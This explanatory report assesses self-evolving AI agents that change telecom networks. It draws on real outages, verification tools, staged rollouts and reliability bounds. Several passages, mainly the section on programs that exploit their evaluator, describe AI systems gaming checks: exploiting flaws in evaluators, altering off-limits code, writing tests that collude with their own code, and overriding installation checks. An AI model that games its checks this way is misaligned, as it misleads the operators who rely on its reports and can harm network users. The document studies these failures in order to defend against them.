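In each of these accounts, work at one remote site contributed to a failure across most of the country. Blocking two sites stopped it, so most of the delay must have come from finding them. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that Duffy has faulted L3Harris for taking too long to do this. An agent with a faulty installation script could start the same kind of flood, possibly while working at many sites.

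Automation could also have prevented this incident. If Bedford is right, the router's failure to configure was a clear warning, and a person overrode it. Software could have blocked any installation until the device configured cleanly. This argument is strong if the agent cannot change that check. Otherwise, an agent that edits its own tools might learn to force installations through because doing so finishes jobs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments, where agents that had learned only from successful, harmless work later carried out more harmful tasks.

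Air traffic control also had a safe option that many systems lack: it could keep aircraft on the ground. About 3,500 aircraft were flying when the ground stop began, and all landed safely because some radar and radio channels kept working. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The cancellations were expensive, but holding aircraft on the ground prevented much worse harm. A mobile operator has no equivalent option, because switching off the service is the harm it wants to avoid.

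### What rollback cannot restore

Suppose an agent installs a faulty update that blocks 12 emergency calls a minute. (The numbers are invented, and this would be a much larger failure than the one at Optus, which lost about one call every two minutes.) Monitoring takes 14 minutes to detect the fault and rollback takes one, so 12 × 15 = 180 calls fail before service returns. Rollback restores the old software, but it can't put those calls through. Some callers will try again and others will have found help elsewhere, but the delay will harm some of them.

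In this example, making the rollback instantaneous would save only 12 calls, while halving the detection time to seven minutes would save 84. Limiting the update to a twentieth of the network would cut the loss from 180 calls to about nine, if emergency calls are spread evenly across it.

Optus's experience fits this pattern. The change was easy to undo, but Optus did not know about the fault for more than 13 hours. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that the company fixed it within minutes of finding out.

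Successes in software look better partly because mistakes there do less harm. A LinkedIn customer who gets a poor answer can ask again, and a bad scheduling rule at Google would waste processors only until somebody replaced it. Many mistakes in network changes do just as little harm. If an agent tilts an antenna badly, videos may load slowly for an hour until the old setting is restored.

So in principle, irreversible harm seems to be a reason to keep evolving agents away from certain changes, but not necessarily from the whole network. This requires someone to know which changes are dangerous, and both Rogers and Optus got that wrong. Optus's inventory listed the Regency Park firewall as low risk, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's commentary that quotes the review at length.

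### Would an agent do better than people?

The best objection to the argument so far is that people, not self-evolving agents, made the changes that caused the outages at Rogers, Optus and L3Harris. If agents would do the same work with less harm, keeping them out would also cause calls to fail, and those calls could not be restored either.

An agent might well have avoided the failure at Optus. The upgrade involved isolating the firewall, which none of the six previous upgrades to the same type had done, and it followed an older procedure than the one Nokia had used at the same exchange weeks before. A program that compared each change with earlier ones could have flagged both differences. It could also have followed up every alert, including those that engineers assumed were harmless.

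How far this applies depends on why the engineers failed. Schott blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the upgrade followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that three colleagues had reviewed it. Schott's review does not explain why Nokia picked that procedure or why its low risk rating seemed reasonable at the time. A more diligent agent would help if the engineers were careless, but if the paperwork was wrong, an agent that followed it perfectly would have blocked the same calls. Accounts of the Optus failure suggest both problems, since they describe ignored alerts and a wrong inventory entry.

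Ordinary automation could also have caught much of what an agent might have. An operator can use a fixed script, which does not rewrite itself, to place a test call, raise an alarm for each state or block the isolation of equipment that still carries traffic.

A fair comparison must also include the changes that went well. Nokia had upgraded 15 firewalls for Optus before the one that failed. Hanson quotes a statement from L3Harris that it has moved thousands of air traffic sites from copper to fibre "largely without service interruption". Those successes did not make the news, so a list of famous outages makes engineers look worse than they are. Self-evolving agents have no comparable record of successes or failures on live networks.

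Slow change also has risks. The FAA attributes the November failure to its ageing network, not its modernisation work, and L3Harris calls the old copper lines "increasingly unsupportable". Each year of delay leaves controllers relying on equipment that is harder to repair. The Optus outage also lasted longer because the work was slow. Nokia locked the gateway on one night and scheduled the upgrade for the next. Schott found that doing both in one session would have cut the time the gateway was locked from 14 hours to about six.

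An agent that found and repaired such faults quickly would prevent harm. Ericsson and Telstra are right that caution has drawbacks, and an operator that counts only the outages caused by changes will underestimate them.

### More changes and identical mistakes

Error rates per change can still mislead, because agents are likely to make many more changes than people do. Suppose engineers make 100 changes a week and one in 1,000 causes an outage. That comes to about five outages a year. An agent with half their error rate that makes 2,000 changes a week would cause 52. (These numbers are also invented.)

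Frequent changes tend to be small, and small changes often do less damage. Frequent changes may also prevent some failures. Leaving prevented failures aside, the agent's outages would need to be about a tenth as harmful on average for the total yearly harm to be the same. That is plausible for antenna tilts but much less so for routing filters, since deleting a single filter brought down Rogers's network.

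The other difference is that copies of an agent are likely to make the same mistake, because they have the same model, tools and saved experience. Two engineers in different regions may misread a situation in different ways, or one of them may get it right. If one agent writes a faulty procedure into a shared memory, all the others can retrieve it.

An operator might run 50 regions, each with its own agent and a 1 percent chance per year of a disastrous change. If the agents' errors are independent, one region fails about every two years, and the others can lend staff and carry some of its traffic. If all the agents share the same flaw, all 50 regions fail at once, on average once every 100 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared flaw the operator could run for decades without any sign of the danger.

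Callers would also lose their alternatives. The 150 Triple Zero calls that connected during the Optus outage did so because other gateways and carriers were still working. If the same agent had made the same change to those, many of the 150 calls would probably have failed too.

People also make the same mistakes as each other, particularly when they rely on the same documents. At Nokia, a flawed procedure passed all three peer reviews. Adding a second agent to check the first may therefore achieve little if both use the same model and read the same records. In the antenna simulation, for example, every agent was a copy of GPT-4o, including the one that evaluated the others' work.

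Uniformity does make repairs easier. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the function that had started the flood on about 60 similar routers, without waiting for each one to fail. An operator could correct identical agents similarly, and probably faster than it could retrain its engineers, but it would have to find the flaw before most of the agents acted on it.

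## Checking generated code and configurations before they run

A flaw that many identical agents share is easiest to fix before any of them has acted on it. Operators have four main ways to check a generated program or configuration before it affects live traffic.

| Check | How it works | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | The code works on those inputs |
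| Simulation | Try the change on a digital twin or on emulated routers | The change works under the simulated conditions |
| Formal analysis of a configuration | Model the network mathematically and search for any packet that breaks a rule | No packet in the model breaks the rules that the operator wrote |
| Machine-checked proof | Write a proof that the code meets a specification, and have a program check every step | The code meets the specification for every valid input |

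### An agent that writes its own tests

SelfEvolve adds functions to a program while the program is running. Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari (2026), in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve*, describe what happens when a user asks for something the program can't yet do:

1. A dispatcher looks for a suitable function in a library. If there isn't one, it turns the request into a short requirement.
2. A generator writes tests from the requirement, then writes a function to pass them.
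3. The system runs the function in a separate process. An adjudicator reads the results and either accepts the function or sends it back with corrections.
4. Another component reads the accepted code and writes further tests for errors and unusual inputs.
5. A final adjudicator reads the new results. If it accepts the function, the system adds it to the library, and the running program loads it without a restart.

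The system gives up after six rounds. The components that write and judge the code are all GPT-4.1 with different prompts.

The researchers ran each of 11 tasks five times. Some tasks involved an existing program of several hundred lines, while others built on an earlier function or processed a data file. The researchers scored the results with separate tests they wrote by hand, and 51 of the 55 runs passed. The four failures were single runs of four different tasks: analysing salaries, flagging low stock, calculating eigenvalues and querying film data. The model was capable of all four tasks, since it passed the other runs of each, but a user could not have known which run would fail.

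Writing tests first helped. Without that stage, only 40 runs passed, and the system needed an average of 4.7 rounds instead of 2.2. With the best of three existing coding frameworks, 17 runs passed, although their designers built them for developers working offline.

In production there would be no hand-written tests. A function would go live after passing tests written by the same model that wrote it, so the tests and the code can share a misunderstanding. For example, if a shop asks for an alert when stock is low, the model might take "low" to mean fewer than ten items when the shop means less than a week's sales. The function would then pass its test and still be wrong. The later tests offer even less protection, because the model writes them after reading the code and may just record what the code does. A retry can also change the tests, since the generator rewrites them with the earlier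 failures in its prompt.

Fahim and colleagues call this "test-code collusion risk". They tried to reduce it with separate prompts and fresh calls to the model, and they suggest using several models in future. At most four of the 55 functions could have passed the agent's own tests but failed the researchers' tests, and the paper does not report how many did. The researchers kept the tasks independent, so they did not test whether a new function breaks an old one. They intend the design for consumer software, not safety-critical systems.

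Tests that people write miss faults too. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing a standard set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests in 85.0 percent of cases. Other AI agents then searched for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the known correct one. In only 58.2 percent of the 500 cases did the fix pass the tests and the agents find no difference. So nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every test were questionable. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is a share of all 500 cases.) Some of the differences may be harmless, because there is often more than one reasonable way to handle an unusual input.

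### Searching every possible packet

Most software accepts too many kinds of input for anyone to check them all, but packets are more regular. A router usually decides what to do with a packet from a few fields in its header: the source and destination addresses, the protocol, and the port numbers that identify the application. In the older version of the internet protocol, these fields take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. Testing a billion a second would take hundreds of trillions of years. Formal analysis gets round this by handling whole groups of packets at once, such as everything sent to a range of ports. It has four steps:

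1. Read the configurations and work out where each router would send or drop each group of packets.
2. Combine the results along the links between routers. This gives a condition that a packet must meet to get from one point to another.
3. Write the operator's rule as a condition too, and search for a packet that breaks it.
4. If the search finds such a packet, show it to the operator. If there is none, the rule holds for every packet in the model.

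Suppose router A serves customers, router C leads to a telephone company's servers, and router B sits between them. An attacker is flooding the servers on ports 5500 to 5599 using UDP, a simple transport protocol. The operator asks an agent for a filter on B that blocks only the attack. The agent instead blocks UDP on ports 5000 to 5999.

The agent then tests the filter with a web request, a domain-name lookup, a ping, and an attack packet on port 5550. The first three get through and the attack packet doesn't, so every test passes.

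In the formal model, A forwards everything addressed to the servers, B applies the filter, and C delivers whatever arrives. The network therefore drops a packet if

protocol = UDP and 5000 ≤ port ≤ 5999

but the operator wants it to drop a packet only if

protocol = UDP and 5500 ≤ port ≤ 5599.

The search looks for a packet that meets the first condition but not the second. Any UDP packet to ports 5000–5499 or 5600–5999 qualifies, so 900 of the 1,000 ports the filter blocks should be open. One of them is port 5060, which many internet phone systems use to set up calls, so the filter would have cut off customers who use those systems. Random testing would probably have missed the mistake too, because ten packets sent to random UDP ports would all avoid those 900 about 87 percent of the time.

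A search like this covers only the routes in use at the time. If A has a backup link straight to C, the attack will bypass the filter whenever B fails. Early tools such as Header Space Analysis (2012) and VeriFlow (2013) searched the packets for one set of forwarding tables at a time. Batfish (2015) computed those tables from configuration files, and a 2017 method by Beckett and colleagues extended the search to link failures and to routes announced by other networks.

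That kind of analysis could have caught the deleted filter at Rogers before the outage, if someone had written a rule about which routes may reach the core. But *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) reports that most networks still go unchecked. It cites a survey in which the most common reason operators gave was that the tools do not support the protocols and features their networks use.

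### Language models with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can also help an agent correct its work. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop, in which a language model proposes a configuration for the verifier to test. The verifier builds a small copy of the network, applies the configuration, checks the links, addresses and routes, and returns a pass or fail with a report. The agent turns each failure into an instruction for its next attempt. If two routers fail to connect, for example, the next prompt requires the settings that define them as neighbours.

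The loop corrects only what the verifier checks. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a third of the configurations had valid syntax at first, and the model used a syntax checker to correct 87.5 percent of the errors within five rounds. But with the syntax checker alone, no configuration was correct, because the model invented details of the network. Accuracy rose to 76.9 percent when the model also received a plain-language description of the relevant equipment. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a trial of only about a dozen configurations.

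*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which nine language models tried to repair 231 broken configurations for simulated networks of 20 to 754 nodes. On average, each network had more than 16,000 lines of settings, about 50 of which were affected. The researchers used the verifier Batfish to check whether each repair restored what had broken without breaking anything else. The best model, GPT-5.2, managed this in 25.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 managed it in 24.3 percent and caused less new damage, so the model that repairs the most isn't necessarily the safest. Each model had one attempt and could not use Batfish's findings to improve its repair.

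Agents did much better when they could test their changes. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected agents to emulated networks that ran real router software. Each agent had up to 20 turns to inspect the routers, change their settings, run diagnostic commands and correct its mistakes. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 85.2 percent of 480 tasks. The networks were small, so the ability to test changes doesn't explain all of the difference between the two studies.

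An operator would care most about the tasks that the agent submitted as finished but got wrong. The best agent submitted its work in about three-quarters of the tasks, and roughly one in 23 of those submissions was wrong. The agents chose their own diagnostic checks, and some failures came from solving a different problem from the one assigned. In one case, an agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own numbering scheme, which was locally reasonable but did not produce the network that the task described. Liu and colleagues tested how the finished networks behaved but did not measure delay, congestion or what happened while routes were changing.

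### How simulators and models differ from the network

Radio networks need their own simulators because ordinary software tests capture little about radio conditions. *Agent-Native Wireless Communications* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a digital twin to score an agent's control actions before the network executes them. Its example is a generated scheduler, the program that divides radio capacity among phones at each transmission interval. The scheduler must account for waiting data, failed transmissions and signal quality. It could pass its software tests and still allocate capacity in ways that the radio system cannot use.

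Checks on a formal model, like tests on a digital twin, apply only to the network as modelled. According to Protogeros and colleagues in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, no document fully describes how routers behave, because manufacturers depart from the published standards, manuals leave things out, and behaviour changes between software releases. A search can therefore cover every packet in the model and still give the wrong answer about the real network.

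Their remedy is to let an AI coding agent extend the model. For each test network, the system checks that the model accepts the routes produced by a trusted reference, such as emulated routers, and rejects all others. When a check fails, the agent corrects the model, while a second agent creates harder tests. In a prototype, agents added three routing features to a 3,000-line verifier for about $19 to $42 per run. For one feature, they first followed the order of steps in the published standard, then changed it when the tests showed that the reference used a different order.

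This arrangement is safer than SelfEvolve's because the expected answers come from a source other than the model that writes the code. However, for two of the three features the reference was Batfish, itself a hand-built model, so agreement there shows only that two models match. Protogeros and colleagues also acknowledge that a passing run covers only the scenarios tested. One of the generated models was also too slow to answer a question about an 18-router network within 20 minutes, while another answered it in 0.16 seconds.

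Most formal analysis also looks at the network after its routes have settled. The change itself can cause trouble even when the old and new configurations are both correct. Suppose A currently reaches C through B, and the new design instead sends B's traffic for C through A, which has a direct link to C. If B switches first, it will send packets for C to A, and A will send them back to B until A switches too. *NetAgentBench* (2026) makes the related point that a solver can guarantee that a finished configuration is safe but cannot evaluate the decisions an agent makes along the way.

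A configuration can also satisfy every rule about where packets may go and still overload a link, for example by sending 12 gigabits a second down one that can carry only 10. Researchers have methods for finding the worst load on a link, but Protogeros and colleagues say these still require people to model and optimise whole systems by hand. Operators can simulate heavy traffic, but only in the patterns somebody thinks to try.

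### Programs that exploit their evaluator

Gaps in a check matter more when an agent evolves against it. An engineer who submits one program may never run into a flaw in the tests. An evolving agent might submit thousands and keep the highest scorers. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a search that tries 5,000 has a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one, and its inflated score may carry it to the top. (The numbers are invented.)

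Researchers have found many such programs. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an AI that had to balance work among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large AI model, and scored well by giving 97 percent of them a weight of zero. One user of AlphaEvolve, interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), found that a program had changed the meaning of "length" in its own code. An agent that had to reduce dropped calls on a phone network could refuse any call likely to drop, unless its score also counted refused calls.

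Some exploits are simple to fix once someone notices them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using an AI to evolve programs that choose which data to keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check whether programs stayed within the memory limit, and the search found some that exceeded it. The researchers added the check and ran the programs again. Later, another program got a false high score by altering code that the instructions had marked as off limits, a restriction the software did not enforce.

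Other flaws appear only under conditions that the evaluator never tried. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI-evolved programs for jobs such as scheduling database transactions and placing AI models on processors. Its tool searched for valid workloads on which an evolved program did worse than the human-written original, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. The evolved program became much slower in 25 cases, used far more memory in 11, had failures such as crashes in seven, and gave worse answers in six. One program handled its work in batches of 20 and crashed when there were only eight candidates to choose from. The original assigned work one item at a time and did not have this problem.

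Zhou and colleagues then penalised any candidate in which the tool found a weakness. The tool found none in the final programs, but much of the apparent improvement disappeared. The gain in transaction scheduling fell from 49 percent to 3.9 percent, and the 19 percent gain in placing models vanished. But on the expert-balancing task, the program evolved with the extra check scored higher than the one evolved without it, so not every gain depended on a weakness.

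An agent can also pass every gate while slowly getting worse. In *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a system edited an agent's prompts, tools and control code, and a gate rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. On a test of customer-service conversations, the system kept adding reminders to the agent's instructions until they began to conflict, and the sixth cut compliance from 94.7 to 80.7 percent. The gate missed the build-up because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. An agent whose reliability on a task falls from 95 to 80 percent still has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

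Restricting what the agent can edit makes exploits less common, according to *Let the Barbarians In*. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes another defence, in which a second agent reads each high-scoring program and stops any that cheat from being used to generate new ones. This should work best if the second agent runs on a different model from the first.

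### Proof, and deciding what to prove

A machine-checked proof covers every valid input, so an agent has no untested ones to exploit. The specification defines which inputs are valid and what the correct results are. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code always gives those results, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this covers unusual cases nobody thought to test, and that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

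Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding a single feature required about a person-year of re-verification, which would rule out proof for software that changes every night. Donaldson, who spent years trying to make such methods practical, says the leading AI models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement. A talk from Lean (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

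A proof does not cover the software that the proved code runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes recounts how a programmer tested a verified compression program with random inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. A proof also does not cover anything missing from the specification. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that it passes every test but leaks secrets through its timing. A proof would rule that out only if the specification included timing.

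For the AI agent in *SWE-Proof*, writing the specification had become harder than writing the proof. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct formal specification along with the bug report, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0 to about 95 percent. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote from a bug report alone passed an audit by other AI agents. Most of those that failed left out part of what the bug report required, so the agent could prove its code correct against the specification and still not fix the bug.

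The comparison exaggerates the value of formal notation because the system that wrote the correct specifications had seen the right fix and the hidden tests, so the specifications gave the agent information that the bug report lacked. A plain-language version raised the success rate even more, to 97.8 percent. But only 80.0 percent of cases held up when auditors searched for counterexamples, whereas about 94 percent passed formal verification. Clear information helped the agent write a better fix, and the formal check stopped it from submitting one that only looked right.

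Some evidence suggests that AI can take over more of this work. *Specula* (2026) describes a fully autonomous system that writes formal specifications of system software, and its developers say it is reliable even though the agents inside it often aren't. Because the software already exists, the system can compare a specification with what the code does. Checking a specification against an operator's intentions is harder, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

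Networks may be easier to specify than most software because they already do most of what their operators want. For their repair benchmark, Protogeros and colleagues automatically extracted an average of 12,700 rules from each healthy network, such as which routers can reach which addresses. Before every change, an operator could compare rules like these with the ones that would hold afterward. In the three-router example, a list of all the traffic affected by the filter would show 1,000 blocked ports, and a reviewer who had asked for 100 could see the mistake.

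This method treats any existing fault as correct, and it can't predict behaviour outside the model. At Optus, a comparison would have shown that the locked gateway no longer carried traffic, as the engineers intended. Whether an emergency call still got through depended on how each phone tried to reconnect, which isn't recorded in any router or firewall configuration.

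## Releasing changes in stages, and what a clean trial proves

Some faults, like the one at Optus, appear only on the live system. Staged deployment can reveal them while few people are exposed.

### From shadow running to full release

Suppose an agent has rewritten its script for tilting antennas on a network of 10,000 cells. A cautious operator might release the new script like this:

1. In shadow running, the new script receives the same live measurements as the old one and records the tilts it would choose, but has no authority to move an antenna. Engineers look for crashes, absurd values and large disagreements with the old script.
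2. The new script takes control of about 100 cells, some busy and some quiet. Engineers call such a group a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
3. Another 100 similar cells keep the old script, and software compares the two groups over the same hours.
4. If the groups stay alike, the operator widens the release to 5 percent of cells, then 25 percent, then all of them. Each stage lasts long enough to include a busy evening and a weekend.
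5. Throughout, automatic stop rules apply. Engineers set limits in advance, such as a maximum rise in dropped calls, and software halts and reverses the release if the new group exceeds one.

Shadow running can't show the effects of a decision, because the old script still controls the antennas. The comparison group matters because networks vary from hour to hour. If dropped calls rise in both groups during a football match, the new script is probably not the cause. But if the new tilts cause interference in neighbouring cells that still use the old script, both groups get worse and the difference between them shrinks, so the comparison can understate the harm.

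Small trials also miss rare events. If the 100 cells carry five emergency calls a day and the new script blocks one in ten, there is a 59 percent chance that all five calls get through on the first day. It would take 29 calls, or about six days, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Researchers have adapted these methods to AI agents. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Ponduru to put each new version through replays of past tasks, an isolated test environment, a canary and an independent review before wider release. The survey adds that an agent's baseline can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as its code. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets out a fixed rule for promoting, holding or rolling back a version, based on signals such as response time as well as the content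 of the answers.

A total score isn't enough to decide whether to release a new version. A version that fixes ten tasks and breaks eight scores higher than its predecessor, but the people who rely on those eight tasks are worse off. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) therefore compares versions task by task and gives special weight to any task that the old version passed and the new one fails.

### Two changes that skipped the stages

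Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites, was already releasing its software in stages when it had two large outages in late 2025. No AI agent caused either outage. In both cases, a change to configuration data reached the whole network without going through the stages that applied to code.

The outage on 18 November began with a file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that the model used. Software rebuilt it every few minutes and sent it to every machine so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new kinds of attack. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that engineers had changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The query that built the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after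 the change it returned duplicate entries. These increased the list from about 60 features to more than 200, the maximum the traffic-handling software allowed, and that software crashed when it read the file.

Engineers were introducing the permission change to the database gradually, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database handled the query. Each bad file affected the whole network at once. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the fault harder to find. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence.

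Failures began at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers stopped new files from going out and restored an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. All services were normal at 17:06. A later Cloudflare post lists the main outage as about two hours and ten minutes long, but the period from 11:20 to 14:30 is about an hour longer than that.

A stop rule that counted only errors would have missed part of the damage. On machines with an older version of the software, requests still went through, but each received a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away real visitors.

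The second outage, on 5 December, happened while engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. To do this, they gradually released a change that let Cloudflare's firewall inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Because the tool had no effect on customer traffic, they switched it off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds.

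Cloudflare (2025) reports that this second step triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and engineers reversed the change. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. As at Rogers and Optus, a change that seemed harmless did not go through the stricter process.

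A self-evolving agent's changes could easily bypass staged release in the same way. An operator might stage every new version of the agent's code, yet let updates to its memory and saved tools reach every copy at once after each task. Those files are data, like Cloudflare's feature list, but they can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code can.

### Staging configuration as well as code

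In *Code Orange*, a plan published on 19 December 2025, Cloudflare promised to release configuration the way it already released software. For software, the team responsible for a service defines the measures of success and failure, the order of the rollout and the response to a problem. New software goes first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else. If a step fails, rollback starts automatically.

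A good argument for instant changes is that an attacker won't wait for a week-long trial. Cloudflare concedes that speed is often useful but says it is "rarely necessary". An operator could keep a fast route for emergencies and limit what can be changed through it.

The repair work caused another outage. On 20 February 2026, a new automated task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task left out a value in its request, so the server returned every customer-owned block and the task began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. Service fully recovered at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the first withdrawals.

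The task worked through the list gradually, which spared the other three-quarters. But no automatic check detected that it was deleting far too much, so the damage depended on how quickly a person noticed. Tests had not covered a task that made such changes without a customer's request, and the simulated data was inadequate. Cloudflare then planned an automatic cut-off for changes that are too fast or too broad.

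Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May, a month after the target date, that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements deteriorate. If a machine can't read a new file, it should keep using the old one. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do. It expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, but it is the company's own prediction about a fault it already understands.

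Frequent releases leave less time to watch each one. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs customers' programs, often with several in progress at once. If measurements worsen while releases overlap, engineers may struggle to tell which release caused the problem, as engineers at Rogers did.

### What 200 clean changes prove

A release can pass every stage and still have a serious fault. To see how much a clean trial proves, suppose each change has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean changes in a row is

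(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 200 clean changes, the bound is about 1.5 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial can't rule out 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. An agent that makes 2,000 changes a week at that rate would cause 30 failures a week.

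| Clean changes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 200 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1 week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 3 years |

This arithmetic makes the confidence at Rogers and Optus look premature. Five successful phases of the Rogers upgrade would have bounded the failure rate of the sixth at only 45 percent, even if all the phases had been alike. Nokia's 15 successful firewall upgrades would have given a bound of 18 percent. (For runs this short, 3/*n* is too rough, so these figures come from the exact formula.)

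The bound is also too optimistic if the trials resemble each other more than they resemble future work. For example, 200 good antenna adjustments on quiet nights in one city would be little evidence that an agent can handle a stadium on match day, and no evidence that it can change routing filters safely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a safety system for a nuclear plant and found that assuming independent trials can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

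An operator may care more about the next few weeks than about the long-run failure rate. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, 200 clean changes would give only a 50 percent chance that the next 200 are clean too. That starting assumption is harsh, and a different one would change the answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a range of starting assumptions and calculates the lowest resulting chance of future operation without failure.

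### When the agent rewrites itself

A record of clean changes is evidence about the version of the agent that made them. If an agent makes 200 changes a week and rewrites its decision code every Sunday, each version can reach the 1.5 percent bound just before a new version replaces it. Unless there is some reason to apply the old version's evidence to the new one, the bound never falls below 1.5 percent.

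Some evidence still applies after the agent rewrites itself. If a separate program that the agent can't edit limits how far any antenna may tilt, the rewrite doesn't affect that program's track record. The operator can also count versions instead of changes. After 52 weekly versions without an outage, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of an outage is about 5.6 percent per version. This tests the process that produces the rewrites, but only if future rewrites are like past ones.

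Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence an old system's record can give in its replacement. In one example, engineers are 99 percent sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as 11 percent, because the two doubts add up to 11 percent and, in the worst case, the system always fails if either is justified. Ten clean tests reduce the worst-case expected rate to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1 percent. More tests can't reduce it below 0.1 percent, because the engineers haven't claimed that the old system is any better than that. These are expected rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95 percent bounds above.

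Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to give the new version the old one's record and continue counting, even when engineers are certain the new version is no worse. The new version might be just good enough to pass the tests, in which case a clean result proves less than it seems to.

Engineers need a good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. They may have one if the change is a small bug fix or an extra safety check and the system keeps the same job and conditions, though even a fix can introduce a new fault. Changed conditions can also invalidate the record of software that hasn't changed. Littlewood and colleagues cite the guidance equipment that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Engineers have much less reason to trust the earlier record of an agent that has redesigned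 its own decision rule. The simulated agent that learned to hand out refunds also had a clean record before it became unsafe.

Even if the clean record has to start again, the count of attempted updates must continue. Suppose an operator tests one update a week and accepts it if the test shows an improvement, and each test has a 5 percent chance of passing an update that is no better. If none of the updates are really improvements, the operator has a 93 percent chance of accepting at least one within a year.

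Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by setting a limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad update. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.) If the total allowance is 5 percent, one version of their rule gives attempt number *k* an allowance of

0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

The first attempt gets an allowance of 2.5 percent, and the tenth gets about 0.045 percent. The allowances never add up to more than 5 percent, however many attempts follow. Failed and interrupted attempts count, and restarting the program must not reset *k*. The agent can't edit the evaluator or the record of attempts.

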